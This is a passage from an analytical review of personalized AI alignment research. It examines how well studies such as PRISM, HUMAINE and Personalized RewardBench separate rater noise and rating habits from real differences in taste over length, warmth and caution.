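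Profiles made from other sources have done no better. In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026), profiles had neutral or negative effects on predicting PRISM choices. The researchers attribute this to the information lost when they reduced the profiles to categories such as age, gender and place of birth to match PRISM's format. When they used a language model to generate training choices, 87% were the same whether it was given an open-ended or a synthetic profile.

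### Answers written to satisfy one person

In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) created a test in which personal information should matter a great deal. They took 2,830 questions, one per user, from a dataset that lists what each user wanted the answer to cover. Gemini-3-Flash wrote one answer that covered those points and another that avoided them. A reward model passes if it scores the first answer higher.

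Without any information about the user, the best model was right at most 76% of the time. With the user's list of points, Gemini-3-Flash was right 98% to 99% of the time. Ma and colleagues interpret the gap as personal preference that general reward models can't recover. But the list determined which response was "chosen", so a model that sees the list has effectively been given the answer. No two users judged the same pair, so the test doesn't show that they would have disagreed. In one example, the user's list included communication with a supervisor, which Ma and colleagues admit is general professional etiquette, so another person with the same problem might well prefer the same answer.

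Human annotators also rated the chosen answers as more helpful, giving them 4.9 to 5.0 on a five-point scale and the rejected answers 4.3 to 4.6. This difference helps explain why models given no information about the users did much better than guessing.

Ma and colleagues trained reward models on Chatbot Arena data with and without user profiles, which gives a fairer measure of what personal information adds. The table shows a standard reward model in two sizes.

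| Topic | 3 billion parameters: without → with profile | 8 billion parameters: without → with profile |
|---|---|---|
| Arts | 69.0% → 68.0% | 59.3% → 60.7% |
| Lifestyle | 71.2% → 68.6% | 57.5% → 60.3% |
| Society | 71.0% → 69.1% | 60.9% → 62.4% |

Profiles helped the larger model but hurt the smaller one, though the smaller model was more accurate throughout. Ma and colleagues' description of the training implies that the standard models "without" a profile still received some context about the user, so they may not be a proper baseline. The study also compares a user's profile only with no profile, so it doesn't show that the profile contains anything useful that another user's would lack.

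### A blind test with returning participants

The evidence so far concerns predictions of past votes. For PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues instead asked people to judge new conversations. They trained two versions of the same language model on PRISM ratings. One learned from everyone's pooled ratings, and the other also learned a code for each participant, which was a weighted combination of components common to all. The 530 returning participants talked to both versions, the original model, and a model given a description of the participant in its prompt. They did not know which was which.

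Raters preferred both trained versions to the other two models, but the individual codes added only a marginal gain over pooled training. Like most of these studies, this one didn't test whether another person's code would work as well, so even that small gain might not come from matching the individual.

Kirk and colleagues also note that a pooled model can adapt to people through their prompts. Someone who asks for a Bible verse to read at a funeral probably wants a religious reply, and a model can learn this without knowing who is asking. In PRISM, the shared preference may therefore already capture some differences between people, leaving less for individual terms to add. This matters less in Community Alignment, where many prompts were ready-made, but RBD found no individual gain there either.

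### Which results conflict?

SynthesizeMe and PRISM-X agree with RBD, as both report clear gains over a generic model but little or no gain over a shared model trained on the same ratings. Personalized RewardBench doesn't contradict RBD either, because an answer can suit one person's stated needs without anyone else preferring the alternative. VRF's gain of 1.7 points on PRISM is larger than RBD's result would suggest, but it may come from a better model of the shared preference.

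P-GenRM's results are harder to reconcile with RBD's. On the selected PRISM data, P-GenRM beat a common reward by two points. A rater's own history worked about eight points better than histories from similar raters, whereas RBD found no advantage even over strangers. The difference may be because P-GenRM infers a user's criteria separately for each conversation, so it can pick up situation-dependent tastes that RBD's single direction per rater could easily miss.

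The gap could also be due to topic. Ryan and colleagues note that a PRISM participant's choices often concern the same topic, so a rater's own history may help because it covers that topic. Another possible explanation is that the common reward was a different kind of model from P-GenRM. When Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested which parts of P-GenRM mattered, they removed stages of its training but kept the histories. A version without the last two stages scored only 57% on PRISM, so the training accounts for much of its accuracy. To separate these explanations, one could train P-GenRM once with histories and once without, then replace each rater's history with that of a stranger who had discussed the same topics.

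## How much of the disagreement is noise or rating habit?

On the Community Alignment dataset, the direction shared by all raters predicted about two thirds of held-out choices, and adding each rater's deviations from it did not improve Reward Basis Decomposition's predictions. The remaining third may reflect tastes that the method missed, but no model could predict all of it, because people don't always repeat their own choices.

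### Why two raters can vote differently

Two raters may vote differently because they have different tastes, but there are other possible reasons. One of them may have misclicked, misjudged a close call, or had no opinion until asked for one. They may understand "helpful" differently, for example as informative or as emotionally supportive. Or one may have a rating habit, such as favouring the answer on the left or never calling a tie.

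| Reason for the vote | Same pair asked again | Same pair in the opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| Stable taste | same choice | same choice |
| Slip | occasionally different | occasionally different |
| Opinion formed on the spot | may change | may change |
| Own reading of "helpful" | same choice | same choice |
| Habit of picking the left answer | same choice | opposite choice |
| Habit of avoiding ties | no tie | no tie |

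Asking raters the same question again exposes slips and unformed opinions, but it can't show whether a consistent answer reflects a rater's preference or their own interpretation of the question. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean informative may look very reliable.

### What a repeat rate implies

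Suppose a rater slips with probability s, independently each time. They make the same choice twice if they slip on neither occasion or on both. For a rater who repeats 80% of their choices,

(1 − s)² + s² = 0.8,

which gives s = 0.113. Someone who knew this rater's taste perfectly would therefore still predict only about 89% of their choices.

That figure assumes slips are equally likely on every pair. A rater who has a firm preference on 60% of pairs and flips a coin on the rest also repeats 80% of their choices (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5), but nobody could predict more than 80% of them. For any repeat rate, the highest possible accuracy lies between the values for these two cases.

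| Repeat rate | Slip rate, if equal on all pairs | Best accuracy, equal slips | Best accuracy, firm preferences and coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 28% | 72% | 60% |
| 68% | 20% | 80% | 68% |
| 80% | 11% | 89% | 80% |
| 90% | 5% | 95% | 90% |

These limits will be too high if raters remember their first answers and repeat them, slips included.

A rater can have stable taste and still have a low repeat rate. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a rater with a constant length weight of +1 picks the longer of two equally good answers 73% of the time, so they repeat their choice on such a pair only 61% of the time. Their preference for longer answers would still be obvious after a hundred pairs.

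Repeat rates also help to explain disagreement between people. Two raters with identical tastes who each mistakenly pick the response they like less 11% of the time will disagree on 20% of pairs. If their tastes differ on a quarter of the pairs, they will disagree on 35% (0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2). More than half of that disagreement would remain if their tastes were the same. To separate error from differences in taste, a researcher needs to know how often people disagree with themselves as well as with each other, but preference datasets rarely include the same person's answers to a repeated question.

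### A small test–retest study

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) is an exception. Participants supplied questions they had asked ChatGPT and a profile of personal details, then compared two answers to each question, one from a model that had seen relevant details and one from the same model without them. Three days later, ten participants judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

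| First judgement | Preferred the same answer again |
|---|---|
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 (59%) |
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 (74%) |
| All | 51 of 75 (68%) |

Under the equal-slip model, a repeat rate of 68% would limit prediction accuracy to 80%. But the 95% range for the repeat rate is about 57% to 79% if we treat all 75 comparisons as independent, and it is probably wider because they came from only ten people. Even the narrower range would put the limit between 69% and 88%. The gap between strong and slight preferences is in the expected direction but is only about 1.4 times its standard error. Raters could also call a pair "about the same", so some of the 24 failures to repeat may be changes to a tie rather than reversals.

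The study also trained a reward model, with one set of weights for everybody, on some participants' clear preferences and tested it on others. It predicted 73% of their "much better" choices, almost as many as the 74% predicted by a person's own choice three days earlier. The reward model may still have room to improve, because the earlier choices contain slips too. Under the equal-slip model, a repeat rate of 74% would allow up to 85% accuracy.

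Averages over many people can be very stable even when individuals' choices are not. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which studies how people react to advertisements in LLM responses, repeatedly split its votes into random halves and estimated the pooled preferences in each half. The reliability was 0.975 for labelled advertisements and 0.966 for unlabelled ones. *LLMAdBench* cautions that these figures don't set a limit on human performance. For example, if everyone has a 60% chance of picking one response, a sample of 400 votes will nearly always favour it, yet each person would repeat their choice only 52% of the time.

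### Answers without an opinion behind them

Some votes may express no preference at all. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to some political questions correlated only weakly with their own answers at another time. Ghafouri and colleagues apply his idea to preference data and distinguish four types of response. To illustrate the types, they read and sorted the 44 PRISM cases in which one person gave the same AI response clearly different scores.

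| Type | What lies behind the score | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | no opinion | 25 | a standard greeting scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | an opinion formed on the spot | 14 | a neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | inattention or a misunderstood task | 4 | a reply that merely repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 |
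| Genuine preference | a real but unsettled view | 1 | a reply that agreed with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

A developer should handle each type differently. Collecting more votes would average out random slips, but it can't reveal a preference that people don't have. If an opinion depends on what the rater happened to think of first, a better question might produce a steadier answer.

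The counts are weak evidence. The researchers classified a case as a non-attitude when they couldn't imagine a reasonable preference about the content, so it isn't surprising that all 18 greetings, thanks and similar exchanges were classified that way. They acknowledge that others might sort borderline cases differently.

It is also unclear how many of the 44 are repeats over time. After the opening prompt, PRISM showed participants two responses from the same model at every turn. Kirk and colleagues explain that the model generated both with some randomness, but two short replies could still be identical. A participant would then have scored two copies of the same text side by side, perhaps differently because they thought they had to pick a winner. Several of the 44 look like later turns, including a reply to someone's thanks for investment advice, which received scores of 100 and 50.

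The broader figures from PRISM are even harder to interpret. Ghafouri and colleagues report that scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 (20%) of 683 pairs with nearly identical prompts. But their filtering steps show that only 65 of those 136 pairs had the same response. In the other 71, the participant scored two different responses, and we'd expect a gap that large from someone who preferred one of them.

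A second dataset, PluriHarms, gives clearer evidence that wording matters. 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts that they judged to be the same request in different words. In 17% of cases, a rater's scores for the two versions differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a similar request that used other technical terms.

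Large differences were much more common for the reactor prompts (24%) than for two harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs (5%). The average score for the reactor prompts also fell from 80 to 65 between versions, so many raters may have reacted to the same difference in wording. A shared reaction would not look like a difference between people, but it would still bias a reward model.

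### What happens when researchers filter out inconsistent raters

Leaving out noisy raters can change the majority label, even though it seems sensible when some raters are much noisier than others. When Ghafouri and colleagues tried it on PluriHarms with small samples of raters, the majority label, harmful or not harmful, changed for 18.6% of prompts. In an appendix, they compare samples of five with sampling from everyone. 17 labels changed when all five raters came from the more consistent half, and 11 changed when they came from the less consistent half.

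Their measure of inconsistency, however, compares scores on different prompts rather than repeated ones. They grouped the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and divided the variation in each rater's scores within a theme by the variation in random sets of the same rater's scores. But prompts within a theme aren't equally harmful, so a rater who carefully distinguishes mild requests from dangerous ones can look less consistent than one who gives the whole theme 90.

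This matters because the more consistent half gave scores 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is biased towards permissive judgements. It could also be that people who give almost everything in a dangerous theme a top score have little variation within it. In that case, the filter removes people with a more permissive view of harm, and a real axis of difference could disappear along with the noise. (The 13 points separate the two halves, so dropping one half would move the overall average by about 6.6.)

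Screening out a few bad raters wouldn't solve the problem either. The measure varied more between themes (variance 0.036) than between raters (0.008). Age, education, politics and psychological traits hardly predicted it.

An alternative is to keep every rater and model their habits. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, describe a method of this kind, the many-facet Rasch model, and apply it to a survey in which 11,143 people judged social media comments for hate speech. The model assumes

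log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − α − τₖ,

where Pₖ is the probability that the rater picks answer k on the scale. Here θ is how hateful the comment is, δ is how much it takes to agree with the survey question, α is the rater's severity, and τₖ is the extra threshold for answer k. A rater with a higher α needs a more hateful comment before picking a stronger answer. If θ = 1 and δ and τₖ are 0, a rater with α = 0 picks the stronger of two neighbouring answers 73% of the time, and a rater with α = 1 does so 50% of the time.

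The severity term separates strict raters from lenient ones without discarding either. But it can't show whether a lenient rater uses the scale differently or has a different view of what counts as hateful.

### Habits that survive pairwise comparison

A rater's severity matters less when they compare two responses, because it shifts both scores equally. Turning PRISM's scores into pairwise preferences therefore removes it. The conversion also hides how much of the scale a rater uses, since scores of 45 and 55 produce the same preference as scores of 10 and 90.

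Rating habits can differ widely between people. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, annotators gave the lowest or highest score on a five-point scale between 10% and 81% of the time. They agreed with each other more when they compared pairs, but their habits still differed. Annotators declared ties between 0% and 26% of the time, and those who declared more ties tended to agree less with the consensus.

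Rating habits also differ between people and the language models used to simulate them. Kirk and colleagues found that GPT-4o, when simulating returning PRISM participants, favoured particular screen positions more strongly than people did. It also matched individuals' judgements far less well than people matched their own. An axis that separates simulated raters could therefore reflect a habit of the model.

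### What raters might be disagreeing about

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, argue that most disagreement comes from taste rather than error. They studied MultiPref, in which four people judged each pair of responses, and HelpSteer2, in which three to five people scored each response for helpfulness. After they excluded pairs where raters expressed only ties or slight preferences, raters disagreed on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. They then read small samples of the disputed pairs and listed possible causes, often more than one per pair.

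| Possible cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Factual or other errors | 14% | 24% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| One refusal against another | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Answering against refusing | 5% | 4% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |

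The list helps show where tastes might differ, but the percentages don't measure how much disagreement comes from taste. The researchers read the responses and judged what could have divided the raters. They didn't ask the raters for their reasons or check whether the raters would make the same choices again. If one response is much longer than the other, length is a plausible explanation even when the real cause was a rater's mistake. To test the labels, someone could mix in pairs that raters agreed on and see whether a reader who didn't know the votes cited length just as often for those pairs.

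Raters can also disagree often when their tastes are identical. If four such raters each pick the wrong response by mistake 11% of the time, they will be split on 38% of pairs. MultiPref's rate of disagreement was 39%, but the match is a coincidence because MultiPref also allowed ties and slight preferences. Better evidence for real differences comes from pairs on which some raters strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other. Mistakes on close calls would rarely produce such pairs, which made up 11% of MultiPref and 15% of HelpSteer2. Even strong preferences are not fully reliable, though. The ten returning participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* failed to repeat about a quarter of theirs.

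Unclear prompts are a separate source of disagreement. When a prompt asks the model to pretend to be a database server, one response may describe the server and another may act like one. Raters who disagree about which is better have guessed differently about what the prompt writer wanted. The writer would know, so this disagreement might disappear if people rated only responses to their own prompts.

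*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates each rater's reliability in the same two datasets. The average is 0.65 in MultiPref and 0.62 in HelpSteer2, where the paper treats scores above 0.5 as better than random. Without repeated questions, these estimates have to depend on how well a rater's votes match other raters' votes, so a consistent rater with unusual tastes will seem unreliable. Some MultiPref raters scored below 0.4. Random mistakes alone would lower a rater's score only to about 0.5, so these raters either had too few votes for a good estimate or differed systematically from the rest.

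### Why does prediction stop at 66% in HUMAINE?

The largest recent dataset on how individuals judge models is HUMAINE, run by Prolific, the company that also recruited PRISM's participants. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) introduced the method. Each participant talks to two anonymous models about a subject of their choice, then says which did better on task performance, communication style, interaction, and trust and ethics, and which was better overall. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* (June 2026) covers 51 models and 50,769 decisive votes from 23,707 people in the UK and the US.

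Prolific tried to predict the overall winner from features of the conversations, such as length, structure, hedging, flattery and quality scores from an LLM. Accuracy levelled off at about 66%, including for raters whose votes were not used in training. Several other approaches did no better.

| Approach | Result |
|---|---|
| Numerical descriptions of the text (sentence embeddings) | about 59% accuracy |
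| An LLM that compares both conversations, also tried with the rater's past reasoning | change of about one point |
| Mixture models with latent preference classes | no gain |
| New features that an LLM proposed to explain choices, then scored without seeing the votes | loss of 1.4 points |

The mixture models had little chance of finding types of taste. HUMAINE has about two decisive votes per person, and only 9,681 raters made two or more comparisons, so a model would have had to infer most people's type from a single vote.

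Prolific concludes that people mostly agree on which response is better when they commit to a winner. But each participant had their own conversations, so no two people judged the same responses, and HUMAINE can't measure their agreement directly. A common rule that predicts 66% of votes is compatible with broad agreement and many slips, or with few slips and tastes that the features don't capture.

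Prolific doesn't claim that the other 34% is noise, and says that only a test–retest study could establish whether it is. It had planned such a study but not run it. The October check with ten people is the closest thing to one since, but it used different people and a different task. If HUMAINE's own raters were retested and repeated more than 66% of their choices, the predictors would have missed something stable in the raters, unless memory had inflated the repeat rate. If they repeated only about 55%, 66% would already be the limit for prediction.

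### Two numbers that happen to match

Prolific also cites a factor analysis as support for a natural limit. The analysis found that one factor explained 65% of the variance in the five answers in each comparison. Most participants seem to form one overall impression that influences their answers on style, trust and the rest, which psychologists call a halo effect. Prolific argues that a predictor can at best recover this impression, so its 65% share of the variance acts as a ceiling, close to the 66% accuracy.

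The first percentage measures how strongly a person's five answers correlate, and the second measures how often a model correctly predicts one of them from the conversation. If each person tossed a coin once and gave that answer to all five questions, one factor would explain 100% of the variance, but no model could do better than 50% accuracy. If the answers were unrelated to each other but each followed perfectly from the text, one factor would explain about 20% of the variance, and a model could reach 100% accuracy.

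The 65% also depends on the number of questions. Suppose it refers to the first principal component and every pair of answers has a correlation of 0.56. That component would then account for 78% of the variance with two questions, 65% with five and 60% with ten, although the participants would be no easier or harder to predict. The match with 66% is therefore not evidence of a ceiling.

The one-factor result is still a reason not to count ratings of trust, style and task performance as separate dimensions of preference, since they mostly repeat the overall verdict. But it doesn't show that people differ along one axis of taste. It describes how answers go together within a comparison, and two people with opposite tastes could each give five matching answers.

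### Averages can hide opposite tastes

For the crowd as a whole, Prolific also estimated in HUMAINE how a response's odds of winning changed when it was one standard deviation higher on some quality. After adjusting for each model's general strength, the odds rose by 28% for achieving the user's goal and by 12% for flattery, and fell by 4% for length.

Prolific's conclusion that length doesn't win holds on average, but the average effect would also be near zero if half the raters liked longer answers and half disliked them. In participants' comments, some models drew both praise for being more thorough and complaints about walls of text. These comments could come from people with opposite tastes, or from people who like useful detail and dislike padding.

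### Types of judging

Prolific tried using information about the raters to improve its predictions, but this did not help. It then looked at how raters made their overall choices. It compared each choice with the rater's answers on the four qualities and sorted the votes into three groups.

| Family | Answers on the four qualities | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| Sweep | all favour the winner, with at most one tie | about 42% |
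| Focus | some favour the winner and the rest are ties | about 41% |
| Flip | at least one favours the loser | about 17% |

A finer analysis found about 15 patterns. Raters who had produced a pattern once were on average 2.7 times as likely as chance to produce it again, across different models and topics. Rarer patterns must account for this average, because sweeps repeated at that rate would make up 113% of a person's later votes. A pattern with a 5% share would recur 13.5% of the time at 2.7 times chance. Raters do have habits, but these leave a lot of room for variation within one person.

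Prolific then grouped the 2,386 raters who had made at least five comparisons and found five types. "Selective Reasoners", who mostly cast focus votes, made up about 40% of them, and "Decisive Sweepers" about 27%. Three smaller groups paid more attention to trust, made more trade-offs or leaned towards substance.

These types describe how people fill in the form, and differences in how often they mark ties could be enough to produce the two largest. For example, two raters might prefer the same response every time and never contradict that choice when rating the four qualities. If one marked a tie on each quality 10% of the time and the other did so 50% of the time, the first would sweep in 95% of votes and the second in only 31%. In another analysis of HUMAINE, Prolific found that 65% of answers on trust and ethics were ties, compared with 10% for the overall winner.

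When Prolific repeated its analysis on resampled data, the patterns agreed about 95% of the time. The patterns are therefore stable, but k-means would also divide an even spread of raters the same way each time. Prolific computes the patterns from the ratings, so they can't explain those ratings. It reports that a model's share of wins can differ by 25 to 40 points between patterns, far more than between demographic groups. But this comparison favours patterns because they are based on the votes, while age and country are known before anyone votes. Prolific recognizes the limitation and plans to test whether psychological measures predict a person's type.

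### What the 1% for demographics refers to

Prolific states in its summary that age, country, education and ethnicity together explain only about 1% of how people judge. In the detailed results, this figure applies to how much people write in optional comments. For the three families of votes, the detailed results give a Cramér's V of about 0.05, where 0 means no association and 1 means a perfect one. Both results suggest that demographics reveal very little about how an individual judges, but neither measures how well demographics predict which response a person picks.

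A weak effect on individuals can still change a group's result. If 52% of Americans and 48% of Britons prefer one model, knowing a person's country lets us predict their choice correctly only 52% of the time, yet the model wins in one country and loses in the other. In HUMAINE, models with detailed, substantial answers tended to rank three to four places higher in the US than in the UK, while the reverse was true of some models with a more polished style. Rankings also varied more with age than with any other demographic trait.

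### Decisiveness as an axis

HUMAINE's best evidence of a stable difference between people is in how readily they pick a winner. Prolific predicted whether a rater would call a tie, and the predictions had an AUC of 0.56 without the rater's history and between 0.65 and 0.70 with it. AUC is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen tie as more likely to be a tie than a randomly chosen decisive vote, so guessing gives 0.5. Unlike the five types, this result comes from predicting a person's vote from their other votes.

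An analyst could easily mistake a difference in decisiveness for a difference in taste. Suppose two raters prefer the same response in every pair, but one calls close pairs a tie. If a vote for the preferred response counts as 1 and a tie as 0, both raters score 1 on a clear pair, but on a close pair one scores 1 and the other 0. Subtracting each pair's average leaves the raters with deviations of (0, +0.5) and (0, −0.5). Principal component analysis would find one axis, although the raters agree about which response is better.

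Dropping ties, as Prolific did when predicting winners, removes this axis but biases comparisons between raters. Raters who often choose ties are left with votes mostly on clear pairs, where people tend to agree, so they will look more consistent and more conventional than raters who rarely choose ties. Recording how strongly each rater prefers a response, and repeating some questions, would help to separate this effect from real differences in consistency and taste.

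## Which axes have been found: length, caution, political lean or others?

How readily someone picks a winning response reveals little about what they like. The proposed differences in taste are mostly ones users would recognise: longer or shorter answers, a warm or businesslike tone, more or less caution, and a lean towards certain political or cultural values. Some of these show up in people's ratings, some in what people write about the AI they want, and some only in labels that a language model attached to choices afterwards. Ratings are the best evidence because an axis is supposed to describe how people choose. What people say they want may never affect their choices, and the language model's labels may describe the responses rather than the person who chose between them.

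### Length and detail

The best evidence for any single axis comes from Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, who looked for stable tastes in PRISM. They measured 12 features of each response's text, such as length, lists and refusal phrases, and estimated how much each feature affected the scores that 1,396 participants gave to answers to the same prompt. For each feature, they split the weight that rater u gave it in conversation c into three parts:

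weight = β + b(u) + g(u, c).

Here β is the same for everyone. Only b(u), a rater's deviation that stays the same in every conversation, can be an axis of difference between people, because g(u, c) changes from one conversation to the next.

For length, β was 0.23 and b(u) had a standard deviation of 0.17. Making an answer one standard deviation longer raised its score by 0.23 of a standard deviation for the average rater. If the weights follow a bell curve, two thirds of raters have weights between 0.06 and 0.40, and about 9% have weights below zero, meaning they prefer the shorter answer.

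This spread is unlikely to be due to chance. Chen and colleagues compared models with and without b(u), and the likelihood ratio for length was 103. In simulated data with no stable differences between raters, it never exceeded 8. The spread also stayed the same after they accounted for long prompts calling for long answers. A second method, which makes fewer assumptions, was too imprecise to rule out a spread of zero, so the result depends on the first model being roughly right.

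| Feature | Shared weight | Spread between raters | Raters on the other side of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | +0.23 | 0.17 | 9% |
| Lists and headings | +0.08 | 0.08 | 16% |
| Refusals and disclaimers | −0.09 | 0.12 | 23% |
| Coherence | +0.07 | 0.10 | 26% |

The shared weights in the last three rows are approximate conversions from rating points, at about 24 points to the unit. The last column assumes a bell curve, which looks doubtful for coherence. Chen and colleagues measured coherence by counting defects such as cut-off sentences and repeated phrases, and it is hard to believe that a quarter of people like these, as the bell curve implies. More likely, some raters lower their ratings sharply for defects and others barely notice them. The percentages for lists and refusals may be too high for the same reason.

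Even if raters differ over length, it is hard to measure any one rater's preference. Chen and colleagues estimated each person's feature weights twice, from random halves of their conversations, and the two estimates correlated at only 0.02 on average across the features. This isn't evidence against a length axis, because when they simulated raters with stable tastes of the estimated size and equally few conversations, the correlation for length was only 0.04. With a correlation that low, each person would need roughly 60 conversations for half of the variation in the estimates to reflect real differences, and the median participant had six. Adding individual weights to a common model lowered its accuracy on held-out pairs by 0.02 percentage points. Individual deviations also brought no gain in Reward Basis Decomposition.

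Participants' written comments on the conversations were more informative. At least 24% of participants asked for a longer or more detailed answer, and at least 7% asked for a shorter one. The true shares are probably higher, because the search rules caught only about a fifth of such requests. On average, an answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher on the 100-point scale. For someone who had asked for shorter answers in all their other conversations, the estimated difference was 6.2 points lower, or about zero. Requests also predicted the weight people put on length in later conversations, so they reflected more than a reaction to the current answers. But including the requests raised prediction accuracy by only 0.13 points.

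Surprisingly, length shows up in PRISM even though Kirk and colleagues set a 50-word limit for answers. The median answer had 57 words, so the axis separates people who like a fuller short answer from people who don't mind a terse one. The same spread in preferences could matter much more with longer answers. If the shared weight on length were close to zero, as it seems to be in HUMAINE, about half of all raters would prefer the shorter answer, instead of 9%.

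### Warmth and a human manner

Before their conversations, PRISM's 1,500 participants wrote two to five sentences telling an imaginary AI model how to behave. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed these answers using a list of about 50 values. A coder marked each value as 1 if the participant asked for it, −1 if they asked for the opposite and 0 if their view was mixed or unclear.

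A popular value doesn't separate people unless some people reject it. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale therefore calculate a controversy score by dividing the smaller of the numbers for and against a value by all mentions of it. The score runs from 0, when everyone is on one side, to 0.5, when opinion splits evenly.

| Wish | For | Mixed | Against | Controversy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 729 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
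| Friendly, caring help | 348 | 8 | 6 | 0.02 |
| Keeping people safe | 319 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Human-like behaviour | 131 | 22 | 76 | 0.33 |
| Guardrails | 106 | 18 | 38 | 0.23 |
| Seeking a relationship with the user | 43 | 2 | 15 | 0.25 |
| Influencing the user's opinions | 12 | 5 | 265 | 0.04 |

Hardly anyone objected to a friendly model, but a third of the people who mentioned a human-like one were against it. Some wanted to feel they were talking to a real person, while others wanted the model to keep its distance or found the imitation creepy. "Warmth" may therefore combine friendliness and human-likeness, two traits that people react to differently.

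It is unclear how many people disagree about human-like behaviour, because 85% of participants didn't mention it. People answering an open question write what comes to mind, and they may leave out anything they already get from a chatbot. The coding is also uncertain. When a second person coded a tenth of the answers, the two coders agreed moderately (a kappa of 0.49, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect), and they interpreted some values differently, including friendliness.

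Men were 12.5 percentage points less likely than other participants to ask for warmth (friendly, caring help), and people with a graduate or professional degree were about 9 points less likely. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale present these results as exploratory. They tested many traits against 13 values, so some of the links are probably due to chance.

The ratings offer little support for a warmth axis. Chen and colleagues measured two features close to warmth, positive sentiment and phrases that praise or validate the user, but neither was among the five features with the largest spread between raters. But counting phrases is a crude measure of tone, because a reader may find a reply warm even if it contains none of the listed phrases.

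In *Your Mileage May Vary*, Wang, Cercas Curry and Plaza-del-Arco (2025) studied responses to personal dilemmas, where tone should matter more. People's preferences correlated with their level of empathy and their demographic background. The wording that predicted differences between groups included power verbs and tentative phrasing, which have as much to do with assertiveness as with warmth, so empathetic people may not simply want gentler replies.

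A clear divide between groups may be little help in predicting any one person's choices, as with the differences between countries in HUMAINE. When Chen and colleagues added demographics and experience of language models to their common model, its accuracy in predicting individual choices in PRISM fell by 0.55 points.

### Caution and refusal

People disagree about the importance of safety almost as much as they disagree about whether a model should reflect their values. In PRISM's survey, ratings of safety had a standard deviation of 25 points out of 100, compared with 26 for values. The average safety rating was 81, so the disagreement is mostly between people who consider safety essential and people who consider it less pressing.

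It is harder to tell whether this disagreement affects their ratings of responses. Chen and colleagues counted caveats and other cautious phrases, and on average these had almost no effect on scores. But the phrases were unrelated to whether participants perceived a response as safe, so the count may be a poor measure of caution. Refusals and disclaimers are easier to detect. They lowered a response's score by about two points on average, and this effect varied between raters more than that of any other feature except length. Some raters therefore mind refusals much more than others, although Chen and colleagues found that only 3% of participants explicitly complained about refusals or evasion.

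They also tested whether people reward the qualities they call important. Across all seven qualities in the survey, participants who gave a quality high priority didn't favour responses with more of the wording chosen to represent it. They did favour responses from models that other participants had judged strong on that quality, but the effect was less than one point on the 100-point scale. Stated priorities therefore carry over into ratings only slightly, and a 25-point spread in a survey is weak evidence of how much people's choices differ along an axis.

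The open answers suggest a reason. In them, 319 people asked for a model that keeps people safe, and nobody asked for the opposite. But of the 162 participants who mentioned guardrails, 38 opposed them. The objectors called them censorship, disliked what they saw as watered-down answers, or wanted to judge for themselves what was offensive. Others had mixed feelings because a model had flagged harmless fiction. People seem to disagree about how much the model should restrict in the name of safety, which a question about the importance of safety doesn't capture. Men who mentioned guardrails were 26 points less likely to support them, but the difference was statistically clear only when mixed views counted as opposition.

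*PluriHarms* (2026) provides stronger evidence that people differ in what they consider dangerous. It collected the harm ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues later examined for inconsistency, and it reports that how harmful a prompt seems depends on both its content and the rater's perspective. It also reports that predictions tailored to individuals were significantly more accurate than predictions based on the consensus. Part of this gain could come from differences in how severely people rate overall, since learning each person's average score would already improve on the consensus.

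*PluriHarms* asked people how harmful prompts were, not which responses they preferred, so differences in their ratings don't establish that they want different levels of caution. Two people might agree that a question about poisons is risky, but one might want a refusal and the other a careful answer. All the raters were in the United States, so the study also can't show whether ratings vary more across countries.

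### One word for several wishes

In the open answers, 49% of participants asked for truthfulness, the most common request, and none opposed it. But Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that people meant different things by it. Most just wanted facts or accuracy. Others wanted every side of an argument so that they could decide for themselves, or claims backed by reputable sources, or peer-reviewed results. A few wanted truths that were unpopular or that they thought political correctness suppressed.

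These wishes can lead to opposite choices. When experts agree but a vocal minority does not, someone who trusts the experts might prefer a response that states the consensus, while someone who suspects censorship might prefer one that presents the minority view. In one PRISM conversation, a user treated correct answers about the safety of COVID vaccines as propaganda. Trust in institutions could therefore be an axis even though everyone involved would say they wanted the truth. Nobody has measured how large it is, and the open answers can't show how many people lean each way, because most respondents didn't explain what they meant.

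Choices may also reflect knowledge rather than taste. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked a random sample of 50 conversations and found 12 responses with factual claims, nine of which contained at least one error. In two cases, the user chose the response with the most mistakes. A rater who can't spot errors will vote differently from an expert even if both care equally about accuracy, so in a table of choices they would appear to value accuracy differently.

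### Political and cultural values

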